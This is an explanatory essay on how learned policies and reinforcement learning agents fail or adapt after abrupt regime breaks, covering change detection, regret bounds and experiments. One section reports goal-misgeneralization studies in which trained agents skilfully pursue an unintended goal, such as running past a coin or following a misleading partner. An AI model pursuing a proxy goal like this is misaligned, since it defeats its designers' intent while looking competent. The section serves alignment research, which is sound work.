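# How Learned Policies Behave When the World Changes Abruptly

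## What a regime break is and how a learned policy can respond to one

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, the statistical models used to forecast electricity demand kept overestimating it. Their typical error rose from about 1 percent to about 5 percent over the first few weeks, and specialists had to correct the forecasts by hand, as Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude reported in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020).

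Those models are learned policies. A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into an action or a forecast, and it is learned if an algorithm set its parameters from past data or experience. Credit-scoring models, trading programs and robot controllers can all be learned policies. Anyone who relies on one is assuming that the process behind the past data will continue. A regime is a period in which that process stays roughly the same, and a regime break is an abrupt change from one regime to another.

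### What counts as a break

A regime break requires a change in the process that generates the data, not just in the data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene changes at each step, but the process stays the same. If the obstacles start to move two cells at a time, or at random, the process has changed.

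Breaks differ from drift in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a change as the distance between the observations where it begins and ends. An abrupt break has zero width, while drift has a positive width because the old and new regimes alternate for a while or a single process changes in small steps. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives an example from fraud detection, where new tactics may appear overnight after a rule change, or fraudsters may adapt over months and degrade a model without any obvious sign. The distinction is less clear in practice, as Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) point out in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, because a sudden shift usually takes time to work through an economy and the recorded data tend to show a curve rather than a clean step.

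A rare event inside an unchanged regime is harder to tell from a break, because the two can look identical on the first day. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, distinguishes them by the source of the surprise. A fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve, occasionally produces an outcome six or eight standard deviations from the mean, and afterwards things go on as before. When the distribution shifts, outcomes that were extreme by the old standard become ordinary. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of one such extreme event after another. Hendry replies that several independent draws of that size in the same direction are very unlikely unless the mean has shifted. But market turbulence comes in clusters, so a run of terrible days is weaker evidence of a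 break than it would be if the days were independent.

### What can change

Suppose a café owner forecasts sales of hot drinks from the day's temperature. An unusually cold winter is a covariate shift, because the inputs change but customers still buy as much at any given temperature as they did before. *CaDrift* (2026) expresses this as a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, stays the same. A covariate shift can still cause errors if the new inputs lie outside the past data, where the learned rule's forecasts are guesses.

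If the city builds a heated shelter at the bus stop opposite, cold mornings no longer drive commuters indoors, and the relation between temperature and sales changes. This is a concept shift, a change in P(y|X). If an office opens next door and adds sixty cups to every day's sales, warm or cold, average sales change. Economists call this a location shift. It is strictly a simple case of concept shift, but it has its own name because of its effect on forecasts.

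Castle and colleagues analyze how forecasts from linear models fail after a break. Let θ be the long-run average in the model, and let the true average move to θ*. Forecasts then miss by θ* − θ on average, in the same direction each period, until someone re-estimates θ. If the averages stay the same and only the strength of each input's influence changes, the errors become more scattered but have no systematic direction. These forecasting results apply only partly to policies that act, because a trading program can lose a great deal from scattered errors alone.

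The breaks of 2008 and March 2020 were mixtures of these. In 2008 a banking crisis turned into a deep recession. Simple statistical forecasts of American output kept pointing upwards while output fell sharply, as Hendry shows, and British productivity growth did not return to its earlier rate. In March 2020 governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home. Electricity demand in Ontario fell by 14 percent in April, and lockdown measures cut Spain's by 13.49 percent, according to studies cited in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang and Wang, 2021). Britain also had a clear concept shift. Large falls in output normally bring heavy job losses, but the government's furlough scheme broke that relation by paying the wages of idle staff, as the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* explains. Everyone knew the date of the lockdowns,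 but the bend in British productivity was unclear to forecasters at the time, though it is obvious in the data today.

### Reinforcement learning

Many of the policies that researchers test against such breaks come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A trading agent might observe recent prices, choose how much to hold and receive the day's profit as its reward. A break can occur at any point in this loop. Wibowo and colleagues list the starting situation, the agent's sensors, the hardware and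 software that carry out the policy, the environment's response to actions, and the reward. None of the studies they mapped tested a change in the sensors or in the hardware and software, so a claim that an agent is "robust to change" often covers only some of these kinds of change.

### Keeping a policy up to date

An operator can leave a deployed policy frozen, with the parameters it had on the day of deployment. The policy in use is then exactly the one the operator tested, but any systematic error that appears will persist. A frozen policy still responds to new data in a limited way. For example, a forecaster that takes yesterday's demand as an input will register a fall. But it responds according to the relations it learned before the change, and the French models overpredicted even though the previous day's demand was among their inputs.

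Periodic retraining refits the policy at set intervals, such as every month or quarter, usually on a moving window of recent data. After a break, the window contains data from both regimes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that a window of W observations is free of old-regime data after exactly W steps. With a window of 250 trading days, half of the data still come from the old regime six months after a crash. The policy also can't use new data until the next retraining date, which adds to the delay.

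Online updating changes the parameters after every observation. One common scheme multiplies the weight of old observations by a factor α at each step, so the old regime's share of the estimate halves every ln 2 / ln(1/α) steps. With α at 0.99, that is about 69 observations. After 100 observations, the old regime still makes up 37 percent of the estimate, whereas a window of 100 would have dropped it. A smaller α forgets faster, but the estimate then relies on fewer observations and fluctuates more in calm periods. Castle and colleagues compare this tradeoff to insurance, because forecasts that recover quickly from shifts are usually noisier the rest of the time.

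Replacing the old trend with one estimated from very recent data can make forecasts much more accurate. For British productivity after 2008, it cut the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses heavily, from 3.63 to 1.21. These figures come from the Economics Observatory article by Castle and Hendry, who work on such methods themselves and picked a series in which the trend really had broken.

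A policy can also adapt without changing its parameters by using its context, which is the record of recent observations, actions, rewards and saved notes that it receives as part of its input. AI agents built on large language models often adapt this way, as do some reinforcement learning agents. A longer record gives the agent more evidence in a stable world, but after a break some of that evidence is out of date, and the agent has to work out which. Run and Ding (2026) describe this weakness in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*.

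*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 20 current models manage this. The agents worked through series of tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and course registration, and could save notes from one task to the next. At 26 points, the experimenters changed something without notice, such as a rule, a location or a permission. The best scorer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 81 out of 100 over all tasks but only 50 on the tasks where a change first took effect. The notes were also slow to reflect the changes. Where they had been correct before a change, they contained 21 percent of the necessary corrections after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth.

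### Graceful failure, stale persistence and amplification

A policy fails gracefully if its performance falls by a limited amount and the system then signals the problem, recovers, or hands over to a fallback, which is a simple action or rule set in advance. In stale persistence, the system keeps acting as if the old regime still held. In amplification, the system's own actions make the shock larger, for itself or for others.

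To tell these apart, an observer needs to know how far performance fell from its level before the break to its lowest point (the peak loss) and how long it took to recover to a stated target. For that target, Run and Ding propose a chosen fraction of what the best policy for the new regime would earn, averaged over several steps so that one lucky step does not count as recovery. The observer also has to record whether the system raised an alarm or switched to its fallback, and how its actions affected other people.

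Peak loss and recovery time should be reported separately. *RESMETRIC* (2025) contrasts a deep, short dip with a shallow, long one, and an average over the whole period can be the same for both. Recovery can also differ after nearly equal falls. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the advantage that agents gained from their saved experience fell by about 36 points when resources were moved or renamed, and by about 37 when different tools became necessary. Three tasks later, the agents had recovered almost all of the loss from the resource changes but were still nearly 9 points short after the tool changes. To measure the total loss from a break, researchers use dynamic regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than one that is always the best for the current regime.

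A policy that persists with stale behaviour after a break tends to make errors that keep the same sign. Human forecasters can do this too. After 2008 Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, issued a new five-year productivity forecast every six months and kept projecting a return to the old growth rate. Plotted on a single chart, the forecasts look like the spines of a hedgehog, all pointing the same way. The performance lost by not adapting is easier to isolate in an experiment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) measures it as the agent's best performance before the change minus its performance afterwards without any adaptation.

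Amplification is the hardest to measure, because measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without the policy. Predictions prompt actions that change the world being predicted. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) connects this to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past statistical patterns are a poor basis for economic policy because any policy disturbs them. If a fund's program sells because prices are falling, and its selling pushes them lower, an assessment of the program should count other holders' losses as well as the fund's own.

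One system can respond in several of these ways at once, and how we classify its response may depend on what we count as part of the system. The frozen French model persisted in its old pattern, but the forecasting operation around it came closer to graceful failure because people noticed and corrected the model's output. Many of the agents in the notes experiment recovered much of their score even though their notes were still partly out of date. A trading program that sells early may limit its own losses while deepening everyone else's.

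### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can prove limits on how fast any method can notice a change or how much it must lose, but only for changes that fit their assumptions. In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows exactly what changed. Wibowo and colleagues stress that nobody can yet reliably work this out from performance data alone. However, the environments are usually small, and the researcher chooses the break. Comparative tests, which put several detection or adaptation methods through the same break, are the most direct guide to choosing a method, though they share these limitations.

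A backtest replays a trading policy on past market data. The crashes in it are real, but the prices usually do not respond to the policy's trades, so amplification cannot appear. A designer who knows what happened in 2008 can also tune the policy to survive it. Records of actual funds include real money and real market reactions, but they rarely show what the policy was or whether a manager overrode it, and funds that collapse tend to drop out of the databases. Most of the evidence on amplification comes from market data, where the cause of a price move is disputable, and from simulations, where the cause is known but the modeller specified the traders' behaviour.

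Most reports on deployed systems describe what happened without a comparison group. Surveys give even less detail. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that around 35 percent of the 26 banks surveyed in August 2020 said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models, but the banks described the size of the harm only as "small" or "large".

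## What theory says about noticing a change and adapting to it

A single bad day is rarely enough evidence that a regime has ended. Waiting for more evidence prolongs the losses if it has, but reacting to every bad day means discarding policies that still work. Statisticians have studied this tradeoff since the 1950s, when manufacturers wanted to detect quickly that a machine had slipped out of adjustment, and they can prove how fast the best possible alarm is.

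### How long an alarm takes

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It needs a distribution for the old regime, P₀, and one for the new regime, P₁. After each observation x, it computes log(P₁(x)/P₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely under the new regime and negative if it is more likely under the old one. The detector adds this number to a running score, and if the score falls below zero, it resets to zero. Without the reset, a long calm period would build up a large negative score that a break would first have to cancel. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) writes the rule in one line:

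score(n) = max(0, score(n−1) + log(P₁(xₙ)/P₀(xₙ)))

The detector raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold. Suppose readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a break would raise their mean from 0 to 1. The logarithm for a reading x is then x − 0.5. Readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.2, 1.9 and 0.4 give scores of 0, 0, 0.7, 2.1 and 2.0. If the threshold is 6.9, these readings do not trigger an alarm.

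A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, written γ, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden asked which detector has the shortest average delay for a given γ. He judged each detector by its worst case, over all possible dates for the break and, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out, over all possible data before it. He proved that as false alarms become rarer, the shortest achievable delay approaches

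log γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

and that CUSUM achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. In 1986 George Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, and not only in the limit.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P₁‖P₀) measures how different the two distributions are. It equals the average amount each observation adds to the running sum after the new regime begins. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that a detector with a false-alarm budget of γ must collect log γ units of evidence, and each observation supplies D of them on average.

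For two bell curves with the same spread, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 observations, log γ is 6.9. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 6.9/0.5, or 14 observations, and detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 6.9/0.125, or 55. The formula is rough for small shifts because it leaves out terms that are negligible only when false alarms are extremely rare. A standard refinement, which accounts for the resets at zero and for the score overshooting its threshold, gives about 10 and 31 observations instead.

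*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that faint changes take longer to detect than stark ones. In markets, a change in average return is far harder to detect than a change in volatility because it is tiny next to the daily noise. If daily returns follow a bell curve and their standard deviation triples, D is about 2.9 and the formula gives a delay of two or three days. For average returns, investors measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its annual returns. After T years, the t-statistic (the average return divided by its own margin of error) is about the Sharpe ratio times √T. A strategy with a respectable Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, the customary threshold for ruling out luck.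 Using daily instead of monthly returns doesn't shorten this. If the strategy stops working, the shortfall takes another four years to reach the same threshold, even if the operator knew the old average exactly.

These optimality results assume independent observations and known distributions. Market volatility comes in clusters, so a detector designed for independent observations will give more false alarms than its threshold implies. The operator also rarely knows P₁ in advance, though a moderate error in it may add little delay. By the refined calculation, a detector tuned for a shift of one standard deviation detects a shift of half that size after about 39 observations, compared with 31 for a detector tuned to the smaller shift. Delays on real data may differ from these calculated values.

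The choice of what to monitor can matter more. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) trained an agent to control simulated traffic lights and applied the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, to its total reward. The test detected an increase in traffic but missed a later decrease, because the new rewards were within the range the agent had already seen. The agent still did better in the lighter traffic, but it did not explore again to find out whether a different policy was now best.

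### Memory against speed

A policy can also adapt without an alarm, by gradually discounting old data. Suppose sales run at 100 a day and drop abruptly to 80. A 50-day moving average is still at 90 after 25 days and reaches 80 only on day 50. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation. After n days the error is 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 2 on day 22.

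The smoothed estimate is noisier than the 50-day average in calm times. If daily sales vary around their level with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation is 1.4 for the 50-day average and 2.3 for the smoothed estimate. A 19-day moving average would be as noisy as the smoothed estimate, so the smoothing has an effective memory of only 19 days in calm periods.

The best window length depends on how often breaks occur. With a window of W days, the squared errors caused by old data add up to about 20² × W/3 after each break, and noise adds about 10²/W every day. If a break of this size comes every N days, the total error is smallest when W is about 0.5 × √(3N). The best window is therefore 27 days if breaks come every 1,000 days and 14 days if they come every 250. A 50-day window is best only if breaks come about every 3,300 days. The operator has to choose the window before knowing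 any of these values, and a long calm spell makes a long window look better than it is.

A policy can get around this tradeoff with a change detector, keeping a long memory in calm periods and dropping the old data when the detector signals a change. How well this works depends on the detector. A missed change leaves the policy using outdated data, and a false alarm makes it discard good data.

### Level shifts as the main cause of forecast failure

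Michael Clements and David Hendry, in work that began in the 1990s, tried to establish which kinds of change matter most to a forecaster. They broke forecast errors down by cause: a wrong choice of variables, imprecise estimates, bad starting data, changes in the strength of relations and shifts in the long-run average. They argued that only shifts in the long-run average regularly cause serious forecast failure. Surprisingly, this means a crude model can forecast better than a good one after a break, because a model that describes the economy well also contains the economy's old averages and keeps pulling the forecast back towards them.

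After the drop in sales from 100 to 80, a forecaster who knew the old level perfectly and keeps predicting 100 has a root-mean-square error of 22. One who predicts yesterday's sales makes one large miss and then has an error of 14. In calm times the first forecaster does better, with an error of 10 against 14. Predicting yesterday's value is therefore worthwhile only if shifts are larger than one standard deviation of the daily noise and common enough. For this reason, Clements and Hendry favor methods that use a model's latest errors to correct it.

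One reply is that level shifts and changes in relations are not separate causes. Suppose each day's sales equal 50 plus half of the previous day's, which gives a long-run average of 100. If that fraction rises from a half to 0.6, the average rises to 125. The relation between days changed, but the forecaster sees a level shift. Clements and Hendry's result concerns shifts in the average, whatever their cause, so it still holds. But the term "level shift" then describes the symptom and not necessarily the cause. A second reply is that a policy that acts can fail without a level shift. A fund that borrows more the calmer markets have recently been can suffer ruinous losses when volatility triples, even if average returns don't change.

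### Why a converged agent stays stale

A forecaster sees the outcome whether or not the forecast was right, but a reinforcement learning agent often sees only the result of the action it took. Its policy can therefore stay out of date however quickly it discards old data. Suppose an agent with ten actions has settled on the best one and picks an action at random 1 percent of the time. It tries each of the other actions about once in 1,000 steps. If one of those actions becomes much better, the agent's rewards hardly change, so a detector that monitors the rewards has almost no evidence of the change.

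A single lucky try is usually not enough to change the policy either. Suppose the agent earns 80 from its usual action and estimates that another action is worth 50, but a break has just raised that action's value to 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value. The estimate passes 80 after nine tries, which take about 9,000 steps, or about 36 years at one decision per trading day. If the improvement requires two particular unfamiliar actions in a row, random exploration finds it about once in a million attempts.

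An agent notices a change sooner if its usual action gets worse, because every step then provides evidence, but it may still fail to find a replacement. De la Rosa and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. They moved the goal to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. The agent explored less over time, as is common in training, and its exploration never rose again. It took 256 episodes on average to settle on a new route after the first move, and did not settle within 300 episodes after the second and third. A version that returned to full random exploration whenever the Page-Hinkley test detected a change took between 136 and 175 episodes each time. This version also learned faster from large surprises, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

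Some policies get feedback only on the actions they take. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A small trader doesn't have this problem, because prices are public and the trader can look up what any other position would have earned.

### What the best possible agent must lose

Exploring less sacrifices less reward in calm periods but delays noticing a change, and this tradeoff sets a minimum on an agent's dynamic regret. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Suppose it tries an inferior arm N times in T steps. It loses reward in proportion to N. The tries are about T/N steps apart, so if the arm becomes the best one just after a try, the agent also loses reward for about T/N steps before it has any chance of noticing. Over 10,000 steps,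 100 tries leave gaps of about 100 steps, but 10 tries leave gaps of about 1,000. The larger of the two losses is smallest when N is about √T.

Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines (2011) formalized this reasoning by proving that no agent can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √T if even one break is possible. The bound is worse for agents that do very well in a stable world. The best algorithms for stable bandits have a regret that grows only like log T, because they almost never try inferior arms. In some world with a single break, such an agent must lose at least on the order of T/log T, which is nearly the most it could lose. The same lack of exploration that makes an agent efficient in a stable world leaves it unprepared for a break, so a training procedure that rewards only that efficiency will produce an unprepared agent.

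Garivier and Moulines also analyzed two agents that forget. Both choose the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward plus a bonus that grows when the agent has little data on it. One agent uses only a window of recent rewards, and the other gives old rewards less weight. Forgetting makes the bonus of a neglected arm rise again, so the agent keeps returning to it. With L breaks, the regret of both agents grows like √(LT), apart from logarithmic factors. Each stable period between breaks lasts about T/L steps and adds about √(T/L) regret, so L periods add up to about √(LT). An agent that was told when each break happened and started afresh each time would have the same growth rate.

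This guarantee requires the designer to know the number of breaks and the horizon T in advance, because the right window depends on them. The rewards must also be bounded and independent from step to step, and the bound gets worse if the arms are nearly equal. Peter Auer, Pratik Gajane and Ronald Ortner (2019) removed the need to know the number of breaks. Their algorithm discards arms that look inferior but retests them at random times, using short trials to detect large changes and occasional longer trials to detect small ones. When it detects a change, it starts over. Its regret still grows like √(LT), up to logarithmic factors.

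In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions also affect which situation it faces next, so a break can change both the rewards and the consequences of actions. Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo (2021) gave a general method for this case. It takes a learning algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee for stable worlds and runs copies of it over randomly scheduled stretches of different lengths. If the copies' results are inconsistent with a stable world, the method restarts from scratch. The regret grows like the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), where Δ is the total amount of change in the environment. The designer doesn't need to know L or Δ, but the base algorithm must produce optimistic value estimates and tolerate small changes.

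The T^(2/3) rate is typical of gradual drift. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) cites an algorithm whose regret grows like S^(1/3)A^(1/3)Δ^(1/3)HT^(2/3), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Eight times as many states would double the guaranteed limit on regret. For an abrupt break, √(LT), where L is the number of regimes, usually gives a tighter limit. With a million steps, two regimes and a Δ of 1, √(LT) is about 1,400 and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constants.

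These guarantees apply less to a financial crisis than they seem to. The average loss per step shrinks only if breaks become rare relative to the length of the run. If breaks keep coming at a steady rate, L grows with T and so does the regret. Regret is also summed over the whole run, so an agent can meet its bound over a million steps and still lose everything on one day. The proofs assume that the agent can always keep playing and that the loss on any single step never exceeds a fixed amount. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for an investor who trades with borrowed money. The bounds also cover only agents that update their estimates by known rules. For frozen models that adapt only through their context, Run and Ding list a theory of limited, stale or conflicting context among the open problems.

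### The cost of recomputing a policy

Regret bounds measure lost reward and leave out computing time. Papadimitriou and Peng asked how much computation an agent needs after a small change, even if it knows exactly what changed. In their model, each update changes one action in one state by shifting some probability from one possible next state to another. The agent must keep an approximately correct estimate of what the best policy can earn. They proved that, in the worst case, the average time per update is close to S × A × H, the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in the horizon, unless a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, this is on the order of a billion operations per update, about as much as starting again. Adding a new action takes much less computation, and the amount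 depends on the horizon and the desired accuracy.

The proof encodes a search problem in the agent's environment. The problem is to decide, given two large collections of sets B and C, whether any set in C lies entirely inside a set in B. The agent picks a set from B and moves to one of its elements, and it receives a reward only if that element belongs to the current set from C. Each update replaces the current set with the next one in C. The best achievable reward jumps when some set in B contains all of the current set, so a fast algorithm for updating the agent would also solve the search problem quickly. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams, 2017) had shown that under SETH the search takes nearly n² time for n sets on each side, even if the algorithm only has to distinguish full containment from a tiny overlap.

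SETH is a false hypothesis about logical formulas with n true-or-false variables and at most k variables per clause. Under it, as k grows, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms in October 2026 that take 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n) time. For every fixed k, that exponent grows more slowly than n, so the algorithms refute both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis.

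Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is still correct as worded, but its exception now applies, so it no longer rules out fast updates. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes related results on changing data in the same way, with the chains of reductions intact but no longer starting from a source of hardness. The refutation does not provide a fast way to update a policy, because the reductions run in only one direction. The new algorithms also have no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

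Brunner and colleagues propose replacing SETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture that rules out only much larger speed-ups and rescues many results about exponential running times. It does not help here. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into about 2^(n/2) sets, so even with a perfect update algorithm, solving the formula would take at least 2^(n/2) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows.

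A better candidate is the orthogonal vectors conjecture. It holds that, given two lists of n strings of zeros and ones, finding a string from each list such that the two have no 1 in the same position takes nearly n² time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) proves a version of the conjecture for one restricted kind of circuit and reports that the full conjecture is still open. *A Structural Investigation of the Approximability of Polynomial-Time Problems* (2022) reduces orthogonal vectors to approximation problems much like the set search. The theorem about changing agents could probably be rebuilt on this conjecture, but someone would have to write the proof, and it would still depend on an unproven conjecture when several related ones have just been refuted.

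Papadimitriou and Peng had warned that a worst-case result can never settle questions about deep learning. They took theirs as a hint that restarting may be better than updating. Without the hypothesis, the case for restarting needs support from experiments and the regret bounds.

### When the policy causes the break

Lucas's critique of economic policy concerns breaks that the policy itself causes, whereas the results so far treat the break as something that happens to the policy. People act on what they expect the government to do, so when the government changes its rule, they change their behavior, and relations estimated under the old rule stop holding. Suppose past data show that firms invest more whenever the government introduces a tax credit for investment. If the government then starts to offer the credit in every recession, firms will learn to delay investment when they expect a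 recession, so that they can claim the credit. A model fitted to the past data would predict that the credit raises investment in a downturn, but the policy based on that model would deepen the fall in investment.

A learned policy can stop working because its use changes how people behave. If a lender's model favors applicants with few credit cards, applicants will close cards before they apply, and the number of cards will no longer predict who repays. A trading rule fitted to a market in which few people used it may fail once many do, particularly if they are all forced to sell at once. Retraining on recent data does not fully solve this, because people will respond to the new policy too.

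Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the rule changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them, and to derive their behavior from it. One reply from critics is that the critique shows a relation can break, but not that it will break by enough to matter. How far behavior shifts has to be measured. People may not notice a small change in policy, or it may lie within the range they have already experienced, and the old relation then remains a fair guide.

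The other reply is that models built on preferences fail too. They usually assume that people's expectations are right on average. Hendry objects that after an unexpected shift in level, people who relied on the old distribution are wrong in the same direction for some time, just as forecasters are. A model that assumes otherwise will misjudge their behavior when it matters most. The financial crisis was a shift of this kind, and knowing people's preferences would not have revealed when it would happen. Breaks that a policy itself causes are easier to anticipate, because they become more likely when an operator deploys the policy or scales it up, or when competitors copy it.

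## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents whose environment changes

Researchers can measure how much a change in the environment hurts an agent's performance by making the change at a known moment and running the same agent in an unchanged copy for comparison. In most of these experiments, the agents keep acting for a while as they did before the change, as the theory predicts for agents that have stopped exploring. Some robots, however, recover from a broken leg or a slippery floor in seconds or minutes, and much of the difference comes from how their designers trained them.

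### Small worlds

When de la Rosa and colleagues moved the goal in their grid world, only the agent that restarted exploration after an alarm found a new route every time. Its method, MORPHIN, also adjusts how much the agent learns from each step. After a step, Q-learning compares the value it had estimated for the action with the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the new position. A standard Q-learning agent closes a tenth of that gap. MORPHIN sets the fraction according to the size of the gap:

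fraction = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^(k − |gap|))

Here α is the usual fraction, 0.1, and α_max is the maximum. The researchers set k, the gap at which the fraction is halfway between the two, to 5. With a gap of 1 the fraction stays close to 0.1, and with a gap of 10 it almost reaches the maximum. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, so an agent that found nothing in the old corner revised its estimate about as fast as the formula allows.

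Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps and the standard agent about 40,700. MORPHIN also kept high estimates for routes to earlier goals, while the standard agent overwrote its own. The results don't show that this helped when an earlier goal returned, although it should. The goal alternated between two corners, and MORPHIN took 136 episodes to settle after the first move, to a new corner, and 175 after the second, back to the original corner. One likely reason is that every alarm resets exploration to fully random, and the agent can't settle until exploration has declined, whatever its table contains.

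In another experiment, the agents gained a new "jump" action after 300 episodes. The standard agent kept to its old route for the remaining 100 episodes, while MORPHIN found a better one that used the jump. Adding the action to MORPHIN's table automatically restarted exploration, so the result shows what an agent can do when it does not have to detect the change itself.

Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, tested gradual forgetting with no alarm to signal a change. Their agents moved through a maze to intercept a reward that traveled along a fixed path, and their policies drifted slightly back towards random choice after every episode. Once an agent had succeeded in four of its last five episodes, the reward switched to a path on which none of the previously successful sequences of moves could intercept it. With a forgetting rate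 of 1 percent, an agent needed 57 episodes on average to learn the first path and 171 to learn the second. At 5 percent, it needed 108 and 122. At 10 percent, it forgot almost as fast as it learned, and needed 371 and 381. The total number of episodes for both paths was lowest at 2 percent.

The same team simulated a hybrid agent that uses a quantum search technique to find winning sequences in fewer tries. This agent learned both paths faster, and its total was lowest at a forgetting rate of 5 percent. The best forgetting rate therefore depends on both how fast the agent learns and how often the world changes. But when the switch came after exactly 100 episodes, the hybrid agent's chance of success dropped to about a tenth of the ordinary agent's, because its faster learning had made it favor the old path more strongly. It overtook the ordinary agent only after about 60 more episodes.

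### Skilled pursuit of an outdated goal

A frozen policy can't relearn, but it may still look competent after a change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents still cleared the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but they ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way.

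Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward, so no learner could have determined from that data which goal the designers meant. An operator whose data come from a single regime has the same problem, because they cannot distinguish two quantities that have always moved together until a break separates them. The failure became much less common when the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels.

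This kind of failure is harder to catch than a loss of skill. An operator who monitored the CoinRun agents' collisions, falls or speed would have seen nothing wrong, and would have found the problem only by counting the coins they collected.

Evidence of failure doesn't help a policy that never learned to use it. In another set of experiments on goal misgeneralization, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit colored spheres in an order it had to discover. In training, it could follow a partner that took the correct route. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent kept following and incurred repeated penalties, even though the penalties were among its inputs. Following had always earned reward in training, so the agent had never needed to use the penalties to decide whether to stop.

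### Networks that become slow to learn

Continuing to train a policy may not prevent stale behavior, because neural networks that train for a long time on changing data can become worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89 percent on early tasks to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model, although the tasks had not become harder.

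The same problem appeared in a reinforcement learning experiment. A simulated four-legged robot was trained to walk while the friction between its feet and the ground repeatedly changed. With a standard training algorithm, the robot learned well at first, but its performance deteriorated as the changes continued. In networks that deteriorate this way, many units stop responding to any input, others duplicate one another, and the connection weights grow so large that ordinary updates barely alter the network's behavior.

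The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a very small share of the network's units. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes to the network's output and resets the least useful ones. A reset unit gets random incoming connections, as in a new network, and outgoing connections of zero, so the reset barely changes the current policy. The algorithm then doesn't reset that unit again for a while, so that it has time to become useful. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, the algorithm kept the walking robot learning through the friction changes.

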